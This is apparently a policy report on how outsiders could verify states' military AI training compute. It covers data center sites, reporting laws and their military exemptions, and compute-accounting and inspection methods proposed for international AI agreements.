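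Even at a site that holds only AI chips, the cooling equipment shows capacity but not how much of it is in use. Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Thermal images could help show whether a hall is running, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 meters. But training and inference both produce heat, so the verifier would still need job logs or an inspection to tell them apart.

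### The Utah Data Center

The best-known secret computing site in the United States became public through its construction papers. Budget documents showed in 2009 that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to build a large data center at Camp Williams, a National Guard site near Bluffdale, Utah, and officials confirmed the plan that year. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the construction, and its site plan labeled the data halls, chiller plant, generators and substation, features that researchers now look for in satellite images.

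By the time James Bamford described the project in Wired in 2012, outsiders knew a great deal about the building. It would have about a million square feet of floor space, but its four server halls would take up only 100,000. It would draw 65 megawatts of power, which would cost about $40 million a year. Most published estimates of the construction cost were between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

They could not learn what computers the NSA would put in the halls. Much of the public argument was about how much data the center could store. Bamford suggested that it might eventually have to handle yottabytes (a yottabyte is a million exabytes). After Forbes obtained blueprints in 2013, one expert estimated a capacity of about 12 exabytes and another put it below 3. The size of the building and its power supply were known by then, but the experts still had to guess what equipment was inside, so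 their estimates differed by a factor of four.

The completed building also did not show when the NSA could start using its Utah data center. In October 2013 The Wall Street Journal reported, partly from project documents, that electrical failures had destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year. Satellite images would have shown a finished data center for much of that time.

When The Salt Lake Tribune asked for the water bills of the NSA's Utah data center, an NSA official argued that someone could use them to work out the center's computing power. Utah's records committee ordered the city to release them anyway. The bills could help show how hard the cooling system was working, but even a precise figure for power use would not have shown how much went to storage rather than processing, or to codebreaking rather than other work.

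The site would also be a poor guide to current AI capacity. If the NSA filled it with modern AI chips and needed 40 percent extra power for cooling and other overhead, 65 megawatts would support about 32,000 to 56,000 H100-equivalents, but there is no public evidence that it has done so. The government also never hid the building, so the case is weak evidence that outsiders could find one that a state was trying to hide.

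### The Army's plans for data centers on its land

In 2026 the U.S. Army began offering its land to private data center companies. A March 26 press release, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, lists the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would pay for, build and run the data centers. Neither deal was final yet, because the Army and the companies still had to negotiate the leases.

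The release doesn't give the sites' power capacity. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres and has 824 megawatts of IT power, so the sites clearly have room for very large clusters, which would be easy to find. The Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal would probably be easy to find too. If the Pentagon bought the 680 megawatts estimated earlier and divided them equally among ten sites, each site would still be almost seven times the 10-megawatt limit.

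The Army expects the Fort Bliss data center to start operating in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The Federation of American Scientists says data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. At that pace, the data center would open between September 2027 and September 2028, counting from the March announcement. Researchers can check the Army's schedule against satellite images, as they did for Ajman.

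More sites may follow. Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4 bases*, found public contract documents that identify possible parcels of land at Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that both bases are on a list of nine that the Army published in November. The Army would lease the land for 25 years. It wants companies to build power plants there, preferably with data centers, and will reject proposals for data centers alone. The sites must be able to run for at least 14 days without the grid. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

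Power plants on the bases would give outsiders another feature to look for, and the Corps of Engineers' environmental reviews may provide some of the missing documents. But the data centers there would be commercial. Nieberg reports that the Army would get access to computing power in exchange for the land at Fort Bliss and Dugway, and neither she nor the Army says how much. The companies may rent most of the computing to ordinary customers, so a verifier who counted every chip on an Army base as military could greatly overestimate the military total. The verifier would need the lease or the operator's records to determine the share reserved for the Army, and the Army could still use that share for something other than training.

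## Legal reporting duties and their military exemptions

A law requiring operators to report their military computing would spare a verifier much of the searching described so far. Several laws already require AI developers to report to governments once a model's training passes a compute threshold. But no public law in the European Union or the United States requires anyone to report the compute used to train models for the armed forces or intelligence services. The existing laws might incidentally cover a military training run if it were very large.

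### Thresholds and exemptions

| Rule | Threshold | Who reports to whom | Status in late November 2026 | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model provider to the European Commission | In force | Excluded if exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer to the public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 | No general exclusion, but yields to conflicting federal contracts |
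| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer to the public and a state office | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Follows California's model; can't bind federal agencies |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP for a model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster | Company to the Department of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 | No exclusion for contractors |

At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, it takes about 3,200 H100s to reach the European threshold and 32,000 to reach the American ones.

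The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to report compute. A company whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, or as soon as it knows the model will pass. The Commission can also demand technical documents that include the model's training compute. It publishes a list of the models, but the Act doesn't require it to publish the compute figures.

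Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts from the Act AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* says this includes private entities, so the exemption covers contractors as well as ministries. Without it, a ministry might have had to report too, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

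The wording leaves a small gap. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems, but the compute threshold applies to models, and the Act's exemption for scientific research names both. Under a literal reading, a company that supplied a large model to a defence ministry might still have to notify the Commission. But Article 2(3) also says that the Act doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, whoever carries out the work. A government that wanted to keep the training run secret could probably argue successfully that this removes the duty to notify.

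The exemption covers a model only if it is used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, so a company that also sells the model to civilian customers has to report the training compute. The Commission would then learn the size of the training run but not necessarily that a ministry had paid for it. The exemption's boundary is unclear for agencies that do both intelligence and police work. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, argues that the difficulty of separating national security from public security may limit the exemption.

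California's law requires less information about compute. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties for developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents. Only the larger developers have to produce the framework and the risk assessments. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), developers have 15 days to report an incident. Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how many operations the training took, so a reader can infer only that a model covered by the law took more than 10²⁶.

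The law has no general exemption for defense work, but it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. The Pentagon can therefore create an exemption, to some extent, by putting a secrecy clause in the contract. The law also lets companies redact published documents to protect national security.

New York's law has the same threshold and requires similar documents, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state could require the Pentagon itself to report, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government's operations.

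### The US order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than any of these laws because it covered hardware as well as models. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, also had to report its location and total computing power.

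The order did not exempt companies that worked for the Pentagon. A cloud company that built a classified data center above the threshold would apparently have had to report it, and the report would have supplied two of the facts that are hardest to get from contracts. But the duty applied to companies and other outside organizations, so the Pentagon would probably not have had to report a cluster it bought for itself. The reports were also confidential, so they would have helped a cleared auditor but not an outside researcher or a foreign government.

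The first reports were due in January 2024. That September, the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No federal requirement has replaced the reporting duty.

Laws in South Korea and China have similar gaps. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used only for defense or national security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to models that the People's Liberation Army trains for its own use.

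### Whether a contractor would have to report

Suppose a French company trains a model from scratch for the armed forces ministry, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold, and supplies it to nobody else. The exemption almost certainly applies, so the company does not have to notify the Commission. It would have had to do so if it had trained the same model for hospitals.

Suppose a California company trains a model for the Pentagon with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Pentagon would presumably count as a third party, so the company would have to publish a report before handing over the model, unless the contract prohibits it. The public would then learn that the model exists, but not how much compute it took, and not necessarily who ordered it. The state's emergency office might also get a summary of the risks from the company's internal use of the model, since Sidley lists providing such summaries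 among the duties of large developers.

The most likely case is a much smaller run, like the fine-tuning example in the first section, which used less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The example run also used less than a thousandth of that compute, so it needs no exemption.

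California counts the compute used for later modifications together with the compute used for the original training. A fine-tuned version of a model that was already above 10²⁶ FLOP therefore remains above the threshold, and its developer might have to post a new report if the changes were substantial. But the report would not disclose how much compute went into the military version.

### Reports that stay inside the government

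US agencies have to list their AI uses every year and publish most of the list, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In October 2024, the White House told these agencies, in a separate framework issued under a national security memorandum, to keep an internal inventory of high-impact AI uses. The inventory had to include each system's purpose, benefits and risks, but not its compute. The Trump administration ordered a review of policies that stemmed from Biden's 2023 AI order, including the memorandum, so it is unclear how much of the inventory requirement is still in effect. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's earlier inventory was incomplete.

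Congress has stronger rights to information about secret programs than about AI. By March 1 each year, the Pentagon must report to the defense committees on its special access programs, which have tighter security than ordinary secret programs. The report gives each program's cost and schedule and a brief description. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary of defense can withhold details from the full committees and give them only to each committee's chair and senior opposition member. The intelligence agencies have a general duty to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. If a secret training cluster is a special access program, some members of Congress should know what it costs, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to report how many operations it performs.

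The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 added several AI duties, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes. Some could produce documents that mention compute:

- Section 1531 makes the Pentagon consider energy and usage requirements when it plans data centers on military bases.
- Section 1534 sets up a task force on isolated computing environments where the Pentagon can train and test AI.
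- Section 1535 creates a committee on advanced AI, which has to identify the resources needed.
- Section 1542 adds a review of AI investments to annual reports on the budget powers of US Cyber Command.

None of the provisions in the summary requires an agency to count its chips or calculate its total training compute. The provisions for the intelligence agencies don't require this either. They cover security, testing, the use of public models on classified systems, and the sharing of AI systems between agencies.

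The fiscal 2027 act could still change this. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the House and Senate bills and found many new reporting requirements, especially in the Senate's. A proposal published by the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but it would not cover training compute. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section on "mandatory grid impact and infrastructure power requirements" for certain leases of military land. This might yield power figures for data centers on bases, which a verifier could use to estimate their capacity.

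Negotiators were still working on the defense bill's final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the Democrats won both chambers. Congress had also not settled the $350 billion mandatory spending request that contains the AI Arsenal. The intelligence authorization has usually become law as part of the defense act in recent years, so any new duty in it would probably have to wait for the defense bill to pass.

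The Democrats have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracts. If they want to know about compute, the simplest change would be for the existing classified reports to include the computing power available to each large program and the chip-hours it used for training. The Pentagon would not have to publish either figure, and cluster operators should already have the logs.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

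*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes putting the duty on the companies that rent out chips. These cloud companies would verify who their biggest customers are, record how much computing they use, and report customers whose use exceeds a threshold to the government. They could do this with their existing billing records, without reading customers' data or code. If thousands of closely connected chips run steadily for weeks, the customer is probably training a model.

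The 2023 order included a limited version of this proposal. US cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Those reports might have revealed training by a foreign ministry that rented American chips, but not by the Pentagon. The Department of Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the department took a different approach in November 2026, with an interim rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Cloud companies can hardly comply without checking who their customers are, so the rule may lead to better customer records. But it is an export control, and it won't show how much computing the US military rents.

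For a classified cloud region, the usage record would be the useful part of a report. Checking the customer's identity would add nothing, since the company already knows it is serving the government. If Amazon reported that its classified regions had 20,000 H100-equivalents reserved for one agency for 90 days, those chips could perform at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. This is a far tighter upper bound than a contract's value could provide.

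The company couldn't publish that figure without the government's permission, so the law would have to send the report to a recipient with a clearance, such as the congressional committees or the Government Accountability Office. It would also need a threshold much lower than 10²⁶ FLOP, or the report would miss most fine-tuning. Where two companies share the work, as CoreWeave and Leidos plan to, the law would have to specify which one reports. If Congress funds the AI Arsenal, the largest known military AI purchase could fall outside the reporting system because the government would own it.

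### The United Nations' military spending reports

States already report their military spending to one another through a voluntary system that the UN General Assembly set up in 1980. Each year the UN asks governments to report their spending for the latest financial year by April 30. The full form is a grid with rows for personnel, operations, procurement, construction and research, and columns for land, naval, air and other forces. Governments can also use a simplified form or give a single total.

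Even the full form would not reveal compute. AI chips would most likely go under "electronics and communications", along with radios and radars, while rented computing would go under "purchased services". The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request would noticeably increase the electronics figure, but so would a large radar order. The form has no fields for quantities and no row for intelligence agencies.

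A better model might be another UN system, the Register of Conventional Arms, through which the UN asks states to report how many tanks, warships and other major weapons they import and export. States could use a similar form to report how many H100-equivalents each ministry owns or rents. But the UN doesn't check what states report to either system.

Participation in the spending reports has also been poor. It peaked at about 80 states in the early 2000s and had fallen to fewer than 40 of the 193 UN members by the late 2010s. Governments face no penalty for not reporting, and many have stopped reporting figures much less sensitive than the size of a secret computing cluster.

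### The accord and the talks of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose compute. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

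The auditors might see some relevant records, because companies would monitor their models "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the auditors would check whether the safeguards work and would report to the company's board, not to Congress or the public. The accord also places no duty on the Pentagon as a customer. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

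An executive order issued the same day could make military AI harder to find in public records. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Researchers will need to search new contracts and budgets for both terms, or they may wrongly conclude that spending has fallen.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to exchange figures. In September they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It wasn't clear what would count as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it might mean a stolen model, an intrusion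 or a market crash. A large training run that went as planned would presumably not count as an incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could honor it fully while keeping its training secret. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could in principle cover disclosure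 later. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

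## Checking declared compute under an international agreement

No state has declared its AI chips to a rival, so the methods for checking such a declaration are mostly theoretical. The central one is compute accounting, which compares the work a site reports with the work its chips could have done in the same time. Unlike spending records, it could show whether chips trained models or did something else. But it requires far more access to military computers than any government has offered.

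### Compute accounting, step by step

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline a version in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do and a verifier checks the register. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.)

Inspectors first establish which chips are present. They can visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think all of this could start immediately. The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Each state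 would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so a state couldn't explain missing chips by claiming it had thrown them away.

The verifier then calculates the site's capacity. The 10,000 H100s from the first section can provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, or 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The operator reports each job, including its code, its data and the chips it used. In this example, the reported jobs are all permitted and add up to 70 percent of the capacity.

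| | Chip-hours | Possible training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 90 days | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Reported as permitted work (70%) | 15.1 million | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Not reported (30%) | 6.5 million | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Still unexplained if inspectors confirm that chips were idle for 25 of those 30 points | 1.1 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The unreported 30 percent is enough compute to train the first section's 100-billion-parameter example model from scratch. It is nearly three times the training compute of DeepSeek V3 and more than nine times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. Under the draft's assumptions (8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization), the same chip-hours would provide about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

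A gap of this size needn't mean the site is cheating, since chips fail, wait for repairs and stand idle between jobs. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so power meters can help explain the gap. But even if the meter readings explain 25 of the 30 percentage points, the remaining 5 could still hide a run large enough to be banned. To rule out such a run, the verifier has to reduce the unexplained share of capacity to about 3 percent, or 0.3 percent at a site with 100,000 H100s. To rule out a single fine-tuning run of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, like the one in the first section, the verifier would have to explain all but 0.02 percent of the smaller site's capacity.

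### Errors inside the reported work

The reported 70 percent also needs checking, because the operator could invent jobs to hide secret ones. Rerunning all of them would take a second cluster of the same size, so the verifier reruns a random sample. For a training job, the verifier loads a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If 1 percent of equally sized stretches are false, 300 reruns have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false stretch. The number of reruns needed depends on the share of stretches that are false and hardly at all on the size of the site.

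In the example, 1 percent of the reported work is 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft treaty has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, and finding a false entry of that size with the same confidence would take about 650 reruns. Reruns won't always match the original results exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so the two sides have to agree on a tolerance. They also need a data center that both trust not to leak the models, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be very difficult to arrange.

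A successful rerun shows that a job is real, but not how much chip time it originally took. Suppose the operator says that its permitted jobs ran at 35 percent utilization when they ran at 40. The operator then has 875 spare chips for the whole period, enough for 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret training, and every rerun will still match.

Repeated calculations create a similar loophole. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. If it does this throughout, each parameter takes about eight operations per token instead of six. The finished model is the same either way, so an operator could claim the longer method, use the shorter one and free a quarter of the reported chip time. In the example, that is 1,750 chips, or 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

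*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to handle duplicated operations. It also lists a related unsolved problem, which is how to estimate the best utilization a job could achieve on a given cluster and the pattern of power use that would result. A verifier with good estimates could credit each job with only the chip time an efficient version would need. That would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate how much chip time jobs need, but an honest site with slow software would then have a suspicious amount of unexplained time.

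### How the proposals differ

The proposals differ mainly in where the record of the chips' work comes from. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, the chips' firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model, and inspectors later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training. This gives direct evidence, provided the owner can't tamper with the firmware.

Other proposals rely more on access. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they need. Methods such as whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Scher and Thiergart argue that on-site inspectors can often make up for technology that isn't ready. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic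 that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, in some cases with small changes to existing hardware.

Baker and colleagues give the clearest account of how the methods fit together. They divide the task into four claims that a verifier has to check:

- The site really ran the jobs it reported.
- Those jobs complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no large unreported jobs.
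- The state has no large undeclared clusters.

A state that wants to cheat will violate the claim that is hardest to check. If a verifier has a 90 percent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 30 percent chance of finding an undeclared cluster, the state will build the cluster, and the scheme will have about a 30 percent chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which would cover all four claims if fully developed.

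| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Requires chips that neither side can secretly alter |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the reported jobs | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check total use, and trusted computers rerun samples | Several technical problems are unsolved |
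| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the first three until much more research is done. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on people and spies for most of its checks on secret military work. The six-layer scheme also covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips working for months, and most fine-tuning is far below that threshold.

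Estimates of readiness vary with the method. Scher and Thiergart think researchers could design and test one version of a secure processor that monitors an AI chip in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. The draft treaty uses an estimate of two to five years for developing mechanisms inside the chips. It gives a hopeful estimate of one or two more years for fitting these to existing chips, but only if states already know where the chips are. Until then, the plan requires inspectors on site or chips to be switched off.

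The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Aaron Scher co-wrote the draft treaty, the 2024 report and the Harack report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Harack report and the six-layer scheme. The authors also tend to want the agreements whose feasibility they assess. But they are open about the gaps. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they describe still need years of research.

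### Military sites

The draft treaty has no general exemption for armed forces, and they would find its ordinary rules very hard to accept. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The state would also have to give officials of the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. If the Pentagon carried out its plan to train models on classified data, a Chinese inspector could block any run above the limit, and foreign officials could read the classified documents. The fine-tuning run in the first section's example is below the limit, so the Pentagon could do it without telling anyone.

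The paper anticipates this problem and would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. This is probably the only way to get military sites into an agreement. But the sites with the most reason to hide training would then get the least intrusive inspections, and a state could move a forbidden run into a building it had labeled sensitive. The paper instead raises the concern that other parties would consider the arrangement unfair.

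Separate sites would solve part of the problem. The draft asks states to avoid putting AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, and cites a precedent in START I, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. A ministry could follow this rule for new clusters, at some cost. The rule doesn't help with a machine like El Capitan, because the same chips can switch between weapons simulations and AI training within a day.

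For mixed machines, the draft would let the technical body limit the number formats that chips can use. Weapons simulations mostly need 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training uses 8-bit or 16-bit ones, so a chip restricted to 64-bit work would be poorly suited to training. However, the owner controls the machine and could remove the restriction between visits.

Monitoring from outside the building has a better record. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles and in some cases X-ray them, but they couldn't enter the site. Inspectors could use the same approach to check that no chips enter or leave a secret data center. They would learn much less about what the chips inside are doing, although power use and network traffic might give some clues.

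The most ambitious approach is a device that reveals only facts both sides agreed on in advance. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes one. Taps on the network cables record the traffic between chips. The host keeps the records, and the verifier receives only a hash of each one, a short code that doesn't reveal the record's contents but changes if anyone alters it. Later, the verifier picks some records at random, and the host feeds them into isolated computers that check them against the hashes and give an answer in a fixed format, such as whether a job was training or inference.

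The host can't replace a record without changing its hash, and the verifier never sees the data. Cankaya thinks engineers could build the system from existing components and aims to keep its cost below 10 percent of the monitored hardware's. But the system is still only a design, and guards or cameras would have to watch it constantly. If hardware faults spoiled one check in a million, a system screening millions of jobs a day would also report several false mismatches daily, and a cheating state could blame its real violations on faults.

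States have used only the older of these methods to check each other. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases and inspected them. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, so counting and guarding objects at declared sites is routine. The nearest thing to a demonstration with AI is a pilot mentioned by Baker and colleagues, in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using secure hardware that keeps the model and the tests hidden from the other side. The pilot is useful progress, but the participants were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions of this hardware.

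A state may also refuse to let inspectors in. The draft provides for challenge inspections, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and gives the host 24 hours to open a suspected site. But each inspection would require consensus on an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the convention, stopping an inspection requires the votes of three-quarters of a much larger council. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

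The convention also lets the host protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. This works for chemical weapons because an inspector can still take a sample from a pipe, but a logged-off computer at an AI site loses most of its value as evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation. That would put some pressure on the host, though a government could have an innocent reason to refuse, such as protecting its best codebreaking machines.

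### Spending records as leads to undeclared sites

Compute accounting can't find a site that the state leaves out of its declaration. Spending records are most useful here because they can tell inspectors where to look. The draft treaty proposal would start with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. It argues that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. It rates these records as very useful for checking a foreign state at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but rates satellite images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and doesn't count on them at 100. These ratings are untested judgments.

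Financial intelligence could reveal buyers who are disguised in sales records. Banks already report suspicious payments, and government units check those reports for money laundering. The same units could look for a new company that buys servers, transformers and chillers but has no apparent customers, or for one large order divided among several firms. A defense ministry could avoid detection by buying through an established contractor, whose server purchases would look normal. It would also control its own country's banks, so the best evidence would come from payments abroad.

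Procurement notices and utility bills can help identify a particular site to check. Suppose a state declares 10,000 H100s at a base, which would need at most about 20 megawatts including cooling, but the base pays for a steady 30 megawatts. The other 10 megawatts could power almost 5,000 undeclared H100s. But the bill also covers the base's other buildings, so the excess would justify a question or an inspection but not an accusation.

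The same caution applies to spending totals. If Congress funds the AI Arsenal and the United States then declares 500,000 new H100-equivalents, that figure would be far below the earlier central estimate but still within the range, so the United States could easily be telling the truth. A treaty partner could check the declaration better by asking for the invoices.

Someone who has seen those invoices may also come forward. The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum, and void any contract that forbids them to report a violation. Its drafters are wary of paying informants, since a government might see payment as a bribe to betray it. In most countries, staff who gave secret military information to a foreign body would be committing a serious crime, so governments would have to change their laws before these protections meant much.

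The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each person who knows about a secret cluster has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. Building a large data center takes hundreds of workers, including electricians and cooling engineers who may not be especially loyal to the program. A fine-tuning run on existing chips might need fewer than 20 people, all of them vetted.

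### Combining several weak sources

If several independent sources could each reveal the same undeclared cluster, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that a given source alone detects the cluster, and ∏ means multiplying the terms together. The table uses invented yearly chances of detecting two hidden clusters, one with 10,000 H100s and one with 1,000. The last column assumes the government has issued a secrecy order covering the contract, payments, seller and staff.

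| Source | Without a secrecy order | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | 20% | 2% |
| Financial intelligence | 25% | 5% |
| Chip sales records | 40% | 10% |
| Whistleblowers | 15% | 5% |
| Satellite images and power data, 10,000 chips | 50% | 50% |
| Satellite images and power data, 1,000 chips | 5% | 5% |
| **Combined, 10,000 chips** | **85%** | **60%** |
| **Combined, 1,000 chips** | **71%** | **24%** |

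Without an order, the chance of detecting the larger cluster is 1 − (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.50) = 0.85, although no single source has more than a 0.50 chance of detecting it. The order weakens four of the five sources at once. It does less harm to the search for the larger cluster because classification can't hide the heat coming off a building, whereas nearly all of the evidence for the smaller cluster was in documents or in what people knew.

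Against a state that was deliberately breaking a treaty, the relevant estimate is that the search for the smaller cluster would be 24 percent effective, because the state would almost certainly issue the order. A verifier who multiplied the chances from ordinary purchases would overestimate the figure at 71 percent. Searching again each year would help less than the formula implies, since the same order would probably still be in force.

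Under a rule that Cankaya cites from computer security, a state has reason not to cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be about 1.2 times the gain if the chance of getting caught is 85 percent, and more than four times the gain if it is 24 percent. A loss that large could be difficult to impose if the state believes that the secret model would give it a decisive military advantage.

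The formula applies only to sources that could reveal the same violation. If the chance of catching secret training at declared sites is 90 percent and the chance of finding an undeclared site is 24 percent, a state can choose the undeclared site and face a 24 percent chance of detection, rather than the 92 percent the formula would give.

### Smaller runs and scattered chips

Optimists about verification point out that training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a handful of companies make and inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could feasibly be verified even at short notice, given enough political will. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, though they say many of these answers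 need to be built and tested.

But a treaty has to keep working as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years and 14 in six. A cluster of 14 chips is smaller than any the draft treaty would monitor, so even perfect inspections would eventually miss such a model.

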